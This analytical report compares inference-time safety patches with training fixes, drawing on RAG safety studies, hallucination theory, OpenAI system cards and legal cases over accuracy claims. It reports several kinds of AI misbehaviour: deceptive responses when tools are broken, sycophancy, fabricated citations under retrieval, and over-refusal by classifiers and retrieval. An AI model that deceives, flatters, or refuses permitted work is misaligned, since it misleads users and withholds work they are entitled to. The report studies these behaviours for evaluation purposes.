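RAG-Safety-Bench confirms the Bloomberg finding that retrieval can make a model less safe, but narrows the claim about safe documents. Documents that contain the answer to the question make all five models less safe, while documents merely on the same subject do so mainly for Qwen 2.5. This doesn't overturn Bloomberg's result for Llama 3 8B, because the newer study tested its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, with different questions.

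The two studies do differ on why some models look safe with retrieval. An and colleagues suspected that some were bad at using documents. In RAG-Safety-Bench, however, all five models answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when a document contained the answer, and the models that did better on these questions tended to give the harmful answers less often. Five models are too few to establish that pattern, but trouble using documents doesn't explain their refusals.

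Nawal and colleagues' results suggest that the differences between models are real. They gave eight open models harmful requests, with and without web pages, and scored the answers from 1 for full refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the same subject and 1.72 with an unrelated page. Even pages that opposed the request raised the average to 2.25.

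With those opposing pages, Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90. Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93, and Gemma 3 12B's fell slightly, from 2.02 to 1.97. The same three models showed the same pattern in RAG-Safety-Bench, which used different requests, documents and judges. Four of the eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, and their scores rose by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four, so the overall average probably overstates the effect for other families.

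Even a model with a small average change can fail badly on a particular request. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B refused to edit a Wikipedia article to claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region. Retrieval is meant to prevent false statements, but when it supplied a fact-checking article that debunked this claim, the model wrote the false passage and added citations that weren't in the article.

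### How far the model's own training predicts the result

An and colleagues found that the safest model without retrieval was likely to be the safest with it, and so did Indira Saravanan and Fraser. Zhan and colleagues' figures fit this well. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that were harmful on two sets of harmful requests, RRB and StrongREJECT, and lists the models from safest to least safe.

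| Model | RRB, no retrieval | RRB, retrieval | StrongREJECT, no retrieval | StrongREJECT, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 5.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.5 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.2 | 44.3 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 29.8 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 70.4 |

The models rank in the same order in all four columns. This makes sense because the same weights produce the refusals with and without documents, so a model that refuses more firmly can lose more refusals before it becomes as unsafe as the others. But the order doesn't always hold. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Qwen 2.5 was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with relevant ones, while Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 remained the safest and second safest.

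A provider could reasonably use safety results without retrieval to narrow down its choice of model, but not to state how often a model will give harmful answers with retrieval, because the increase varies too much. Retrieval multiplied harmful answers by 1.7 to 6 in Zhan and colleagues' table, and by about 30 for Llama 3 8B in the Bloomberg study.

If refusals weaken because models learned them without documents, training with documents should help. Zhan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 2.5 7B on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests with the search tool switched on. Its rate of harmful answers on RRB was 2.2%, compared with 32.4% for a version trained only to answer questions accurately. Both versions scored 54.9% on the TriviaQA recall test. The smaller 3B model improved proportionally less, from 51.4% to 14.3%. So retrieval doesn't have to make a model less safe,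 at least in the larger of these two models.

### What this means for safety claims

Suppose a provider tests Llama 3 8B on its own, finds that 0.3% of its answers are unsafe, and then sells it with Wikipedia search. If the provider advertises the 0.3%, it is reporting an accurate result for the model alone, not for the product its customers use. An assessor would need results for the model and the search together.

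Better search is unlikely to restore the safety lost when retrieval is added. Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document reduced refusals in Llama 3.2 3B, and that more documents made only a small further difference. Roughly tripling the share of relevant documents the search found didn't return safety to its original level.

Adding a second patch can help, but not reliably. Yu and colleagues added safety instructions to the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 57% with web search, and 73% with web search and the safety instructions. It refused 96% of another set without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia, and 76% with Wikipedia and the instructions. A provider that had tested only the first combination would have wrongly expected the instructions to help in the second.

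Retrieval can also make a model refuse too often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can trigger refusals of harmless questions, and that the effect depends on the model. A medical or chemical reference tool with this problem would give fewer useful answers, but its error rate might not reflect that.

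These results are another reason for companies to specify the document collection when they claim a system is safe. A shop's AI assistant that searches only warranty terms will rarely find anything related to a harmful request, so it is closest to the condition with irrelevant documents. An assistant that searches the open web will often find pages on the same subject, and sometimes the answer itself. A safety result for the first assistant would be little evidence of the second's safety, even if both used the same model.

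It is unclear how large the problem is in the newest commercial products. RAG-Safety-Bench covers only small open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, because using its questions on commercial models would have violated their terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models and found that, with copyright requests excluded, pages that opposed the request raised the average score of all six. The increase was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Google's Gemini. The newest model in any of these studies, Ministral 3 8B, dates from December 2025. The problem may well be smaller in newer models, but a company would need to run the tests with retrieval switched on to know.

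## How do training fixes compare?

Hallucinations start in training, so training is an obvious place to reduce them. OpenAI has had some success with this. It reports that a newer model without web search made fewer false claims than an older model with it. But a training fix doesn't always last, because the next update to the weights can make false answers more common again.

### Where false statements come from

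In September 2025, Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a mathematical account of why language models hallucinate. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

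> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above that bar and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the model rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate in judging is 50%. With δ at 0, the formula gives 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

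Pretraining keeps δ small, because whenever δ is large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss. So a model straight out of pretraining will make errors on facts it couldn't learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing would be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a margin that shrinks as the data grows. In this example, it guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples, and about 19% with a billion.

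Other errors occur because models process tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters, which makes counting letters harder. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, spells the word out and gets it right. Models also copy mistakes from their training text, though later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

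The theory defines truth narrowly. *Innovation*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out that in the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a fact is whatever the source text can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states anything that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version lets the errors be any set of statements, but it still assumes that the training text contains none of them.

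The theorem also covers only the model that pretraining produces. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle move a language model toward that behavior.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist largely because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give a little.

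They propose to tell the model, in the instructions for each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with 80% confidence is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with 30% confidence is worth −1.8.

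The table applies different penalties to the SimpleQA results of o4-mini (24 right and 75 wrong per 100 questions) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 and 26).

| Confidence threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The model with nearly three times as many wrong answers scores higher without a penalty, but far lower with any of the penalties. A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both, so a penalized score also needs an accuracy figure next to it. The comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told about a penalty before answering.

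Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the mainstream tests, including coding tests, because they think another specialized hallucination test would barely change what developers optimize for. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which varies by use. They accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and argue that stating it openly matters more than getting it exactly right.

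### Training a model to abstain

A company can make training fixes before the tests change. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models both to browse the web effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table shows the results on SimpleQA without web access, with each older model above its successor. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

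| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |

The small model changed most. If it could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini without refusing, then about 49 of its 51 additional refusals per 100 questions replaced wrong answers and only two replaced right ones. That is a very good trade, but the newer model may be able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, in which case its refusals replaced more than two right answers.

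The larger models hardly learned to abstain. When gpt-5-thinking didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about nine times out of ten. OpenAI has suggested that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This may partly explain the result, but providers still need to test each model in a family separately.

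Training can also determine what happens when a patch breaks. OpenAI found that earlier models often invented information when their browsing tool was unreliable. It therefore trained gpt-5-thinking on some tasks that were impossible to complete, including some with disabled tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with a broken browsing tool, OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. When testers asked about an image they had removed, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

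A search outage would therefore do much less damage to a product built on the newer model, because the model would mostly report that it couldn't look things up. But these tests resemble the situations OpenAI trained on. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, the share of cases in which the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

### A newer model or a web search

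The same system card comes close to directly comparing training with a patch, because OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking with browsing on and off. It used two public question sets. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. One run of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and other runs of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten. The table gives the percentage of false claims.

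| Questions | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| FActScore | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

OpenAI published these numbers as bar charts, so they have to be matched to models with some care. The matching used here fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings, since it gives ratios from 5.4 to 6.5. It is least certain which numbers in the browsing chart belong to o3 and which to o4-mini. Swapping them would give o3 error rates of 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1%, and the main result would still hold.

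The gpt-5-thinking model without browsing beat o3 with browsing on all three sets of questions. The margin was wide on LongFact and narrower on biographies, which contain many obscure facts to look up. Browsing alone removed about three quarters of o3's errors on the biographies.

Browsing still helped the newer model, gpt-5-thinking. It removed 73% of the model's errors on biographies, nearly the same proportion as for o3, and 36% to 43% on the other questions. The gains from browsing and from the newer model multiplied, much as they would if they were independent. Browsing lowered the error rate on biographies by 18.5 percentage points for o3 but only 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking, so a provider that measured the percentage-point reduction on the old model would greatly overstate it for the new one.

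Comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking can't isolate the effect of a training fix. The models may differ in size, data and other ways besides the training aimed at hallucinations, and OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking to browse better. A model can also lower its error rate per claim by making fewer or safer claims. The answers were graded by o3 itself. If o3 makes some of the same mistakes when grading as when answering, it would miss those errors, so this bias would more likely favor o3 than gpt-5-thinking.

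The choice of o3 as the older model makes an even bigger difference because, as with contrastive decoding, a weak baseline can make an ordinary result look like a large gain. If the bars follow the order of the legend, OpenAI measured rates of 0.9%, 1.1% and 5.6% without browsing for GPT-4o, which is older than o3. Those rates are close to gpt-5-thinking's and far better than o3's. GPT-4o's successor, gpt-5-main, was no better overall, at 0.8%, 1.3% and 6.9%. Some of GPT-5's apparent progress on these questions therefore came from fixing a fault that o3 had and GPT-4o mostly didn't.

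Error rates were higher on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI found that, with browsing on, 12.7% of o3's claims were false, compared with 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. The share of answers with at least one major error was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Correct claims per answer also fell slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2, but this change is too small to explain the improvement. GPT-4o had about the same rate of false claims as o3, at 12.9%, while gpt-5-main had a lower rate of 9.6%. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the automated grader's verdicts, so the exact rates are less certain than the decimals suggest.

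A similar comparison from 2026 concerns harmful actions instead of false statements. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports how often two models misbehaved on a safety test of computer use, with and without Auto-review, a check that can block an agent's actions. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 22.0% of cases without Auto-review and 4.3% with it. Astra failed in 2.4% without it and 1.8% with it.

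Again, the newer model without the patch beat the older one with it. But this time the improvements didn't multiply, because auto-review stopped about 80% of the older model's failures and only 25% of Astra's. The failures that remained after training may also have been the ones the check was bad at detecting. With failure rates this low, a few cases could change the 25% figure considerably. Still, an assessor who assumed that the check would always stop 80% of failures would have expected a failure rate of 0.5% for Astra, less than a third of the measured rate.

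OpenAI also seems to have concluded that training is the stronger fix. Its GPT-5 system card says that system prompts, which were part of the company's quick response to GPT-4o's sycophancy, are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early tests on real traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

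### The latest hallucination rates

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that these figures briefly changed to 2% and 9.4% before returning to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

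The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same heading. Such cases are realistic, but they can favor a new model. If users flagged them because an older model got them wrong, the older model will score poorly because of how the cases were selected.

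Outside testers report much higher rates, mainly because they measure something else. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a test of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It agrees with Kalai and colleagues that ordinary scoring encourages guessing, and its main score takes away a point for each wrong answer. Its hallucination rate, as defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

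> wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + declined answers)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, as in the last column of the SimpleQA table. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, although it got only 24% of all the questions wrong.

By this measure, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 92% and GPT-6 Astra at 51%, with Astra's accuracy four points higher. So Astra declined far more often when it lacked the answer, without giving fewer correct answers overall. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes using similar training to bring Astra's factuality gains to two cheaper models.

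*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the most recent figures, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both published on November 17. Artificial Analysis had removed test questions in October that had become too easy, so these figures don't show that the newer Astra got worse.

Other companies' models show that training can balance knowledge and caution in different ways. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a main score of 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and, with a score of 46, about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis therefore ranks the Gemini model higher, but a test without penalties for wrong answers would rank the Claude model higher. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the Claude model's predecessor, Claude Fable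 5, also ranked first for recall but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach that rate just by declining nearly everything.

### When retraining makes things worse

A training fix for one problem can affect unrelated answers. This may have happened in October 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's score on a set of difficult mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926. After the same update, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%, and its share of right answers fell from 46% to 44%.

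With about 4,000 questions, a three-point rise is probably more than chance. But repeated tests or minor version changes may account for a couple of points, since the original system card reported a 47% share of wrong answers for gpt-5-main in August, and the addendum reported 49% for the August 15 version of the default model. The rise is small either way, and most people would accept it in exchange for the improvement in mental health conversations. Still, a hallucination rate measured in August was out of date by October, even though the product kept the same name.

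Similarly, Artificial Analysis found that a more recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. But it scored two points higher on the company's overall index, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have expected an improvement.

Customers can also weaken a provider's training by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. One plausible reason is that training a model on confident answers it hasn't already learned teaches it to answer confidently in general. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its product manuals could therefore get more accurate answers about its products but more guesses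 about everything else. The provider's measured error rate doesn't apply to the firm's version.

Fine-tuning can undo a training fix, but it does not affect a document search added at inference time. This weakens one of the main arguments for training fixes, that nobody can switch them off by accident. A safety claim based on training must specify the exact model version, and the company must retest the model after every change to the weights, including changes made for unrelated reasons.

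### Training a patch into the weights

Developers can combine the two approaches by using a decoding correction to find what training missed and then training the correction into the model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for refusals of harmful requests in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer because the training signal weakens further on. Later parts of the answer stay closer to what the model would have written before safety training.

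To find these gaps, they compare the safety-trained model with its base version, the one that comes out of pretraining. Any token that the base version considers more probable is a sign that the training may be incomplete at that point. The correction then lowers the token's score:

> new logit = trained logit − α × (base logit − trained logit)

If a token has a logit of 2 in the trained model and 3 in the base version, the correction with α = 1 lowers it to 1. The correction rearranges the formula for contrastive decoding, with the base version as the weaker run. In one safety test on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced failures from 47.5% to 0.2%. It barely changed factual accuracy, which it wasn't meant to improve, as TriviaQA went from 51.6% to 52.4% and TruthfulQA from 45.6% to 46.3%. Another benchmark, ToxiGen, fell by nearly five points.

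A product that used the correction would have to run two models for every token. Bach and colleagues therefore train a single model to imitate a "teacher" whose logits are 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the base version. An additional penalty lowers the scores of the tokens that the comparison flagged. They report that failures in their safety tests fell by 48% to 98% in Llama and Qwen models, and that the models kept their general abilities.

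A model trained to imitate a correction needs no second model, but it only approximates that correction. By contrast, Li, Patel and colleagues stored an inference-time intervention in a network's bias terms, which reproduces the original patch exactly. Tests of a patch don't carry over to a trained model's new weights, so a provider would have to test that model from scratch.

Training a correction into a model also builds in the correction's faults, and the provider can no longer remove them by switching the patch off. For example, a provider that trained LLaVA-1.5 to imitate the outputs of visual contrastive decoding would probably end up with a model that answers "Yes" too often. It therefore makes sense to run the placebo controls before training.

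## Which company safety claims have rested on patches, and did they hold up?

Companies have based safety claims on patches, with mixed results. Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its software's rate of severe mistakes was close to zero, and had to settle with Texas over that figure. Anthropic claimed more narrowly that filters made a powerful model safe enough for public use. It published much better evidence than Pieces did, but the filters also blocked many harmless questions.

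### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients in seven months, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company guaranteed the low rate by contract and credited it to "contextual modeling", "collaborative and adversarial AI", automated prompts and human supervision. Most of these sound like inference-time patches, although the company also mentioned machine learning supervised by physicians, so training may have played a part.

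It is hard to tell how much the human supervision contributed. Reviewing every summary would have meant reading about 4,700 a day, and the announcement doesn't give the number people reviewed. A hospital executive quoted in it praised the low percentage of edits by clinicians. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because clinicians correct only the mistakes they notice.

The company compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. But the company's rate is per summary, not per patient record. A million summaries with a 0.1% error rate would contain 1,000 severe errors. If each error concerned a different person, about 1.4% of the 72,000 patients would be affected. That is still much better than 10%, but by a factor of about seven rather than 100.

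The company later advertised a lower rate, fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a second advertised figure, a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, which is the same rate as a percentage. At that rate, a million summaries would contain fewer than 10 severe errors instead of 1,000.

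Texas investigated the claim under its law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major hospitals in the state were using the software, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement. Investigators concluded that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, but the announcement includes no corrected rate.

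According to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, the company agreed to clearly disclose its accuracy measurements and any harms or misuses it knows of or could reasonably know of, and to avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. These duties run through 2029, and the state will monitor the company periodically. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can either disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

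Pieces Technologies denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it countered that the agreement didn't mention the safety of its products or impose a financial penalty. It also said the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so the company had spent several years developing one based on severity.

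This defense has some merit, because a missing middle initial and a wrong drug dose shouldn't count equally. But a hospital can't interpret a rate of "severe" errors, or compare it with a competitor's, without knowing what the company counts as severe. The settlement left the true rate unknown. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would require checking an enormous number of summaries by hand.

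The advertising was also hard to reconcile with the reliance on human supervision. Kelley Drye quotes a claim that the product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Clinicians who trust that promise may read the summaries less carefully and so catch fewer of the errors that the other patches missed.

### What counts as proof

In a case against Workado, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, spelled out what evidence it expects behind an accuracy figure. Workado sold a program that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The case concerned the proof for that claim rather than the use of patches.

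According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed its AI-text detector was accurate for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. An official said in the FTC's April 2025 announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In tests on nonacademic text written by AI, it was right about 53% of the time.

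The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. According to the FTC's analysis, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also keep the evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

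The order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated content, but its standard would also suit claims about patched chatbots. The invented claim about a warranty assistant, for example, rested on April tests with 5,000 real customer questions, a sample that would be large and realistic enough for many purposes. But those tests would be out of date if the provider replaced the model or the index in June. Tests on academic questions would have been inadequate even in April, no matter how many questions they used.

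In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The dispute wasn't about an error rate. In July 2026, the agency had also proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the policy concerns developers who alter a model's outputs in response to state laws. A system prompt or an output filter can do that as easily as training can, so the policy could presumably apply to patches too.

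A lawsuit that Texas filed against OpenAI in October 2026 is closer to the Pieces Technologies case. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state again used its deceptive trade practices laws, alleging that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users, including children. Texas wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. These are only allegations for now, but if the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what evidence a company needs before it can call a product with safeguards "safe".

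### A system prompt as a stopgap

OpenAI's trouble with flattery in GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how far the company was willing to rely on a patch when ChatGPT was misbehaving. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI said the faulty update fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and treated this as a possible safety problem because of the risks to mental health. The case didn't test a numerical claim, because OpenAI hadn't advertised a rate of flattery for ChatGPT.

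OpenAI's quick fix was a new system prompt. It replaced an earlier patch, the old system prompt, which had contributed to the fault. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation.

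A prompt is at least easy to read, so outsiders could compare the two versions line by line, which they couldn't have done with the weights.

OpenAI took 24 hours to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. The article attributes the sycophancy to changes in the reward signals that had limited flattery during training. A new prompt could discourage flattery, but the weights would still have reflected the changed rewards. The rollback removed those weights, along with any improvements in the same update.

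OpenAI therefore relied on the new prompt only briefly. The rollback suggests that the company didn't consider the prompt good enough to keep the updated model in use, though it doesn't prove that the prompt had failed, since OpenAI had a better model ready. For GPT-5, the company later penalized flattery during training, with the large improvements described earlier.

A provider with no older version it wants to restore may depend on a prompt for much longer. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It said that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, "largely dealt with" these problems and some weaknesses in child safety. The company planned to address them through training in future models.

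That remedy normally doesn't cover products that other firms build on the model, because those firms write their own system prompts and don't get the one from claude.ai. The developer of a counseling app couldn't learn much about the risk to its own users from a safety result for Anthropic's chat service, even though both products run on the same weights.

### One model, two products

Anthropic relied on patches much more heavily for the release itself. In June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organizations, mainly ones that defend important software and infrastructure. The two models have the same weights. They differ in that separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests to Fable 5.

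Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to cause serious damage if misused. The company was also worried about dangerous biological research. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. The system card adds a fourth area, building frontier language models.

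When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback to another model.

This makes the safety claim relative. Anthropic is promising that the public gets roughly what Opus 4.8 could already provide in these areas. Opus 4.8 still answers questions about cybersecurity, so the promise doesn't mean the product has no dangerous abilities. The system card reports scores that fit the promise, with Fable 5 performing about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger and about as well as Mythos 5 elsewhere.

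Anthropic published results from its own tests and from outside testers. In its own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. Flagged requests in those tests were blocked instead of passed to Opus 4.8, and no one tried to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them. Testers in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short trial.

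Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every bypass was probably impossible. It aimed to make misuse slow and difficult enough to detect and stop before it spread, and it began keeping customers' requests and answers for 30 days partly for this reason. The claim therefore depends on monitoring after release as well as on the classifiers, and an assessor would have to examine both.

A training fix would have suited this release less well. If Anthropic had trained the model to lose its skill at finding software flaws, the vetted defenders would have lost it too, unless the company maintained two sets of weights. With a patch, it could give different customers different levels of access to one model. The drawback is that if the classifiers stopped working and requests still went through, the public would in effect be using Mythos 5.

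Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, Anthropic also reused some of its safety tests. It measured how often Mythos 5 behaved in misaligned ways, such as deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. That inference is reasonable for behavior that the classifiers don't affect. But the retrieval experiments show that the same weights can behave quite differently once a provider adds something around them, so a test of Fable 5 itself would be better evidence.

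### How much the filters block

The main complaint was that the classifiers blocked too much. Anthropic had said at launch that it had tuned them cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected results from independent testers, who saw higher rates.

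| What was counted | Share that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

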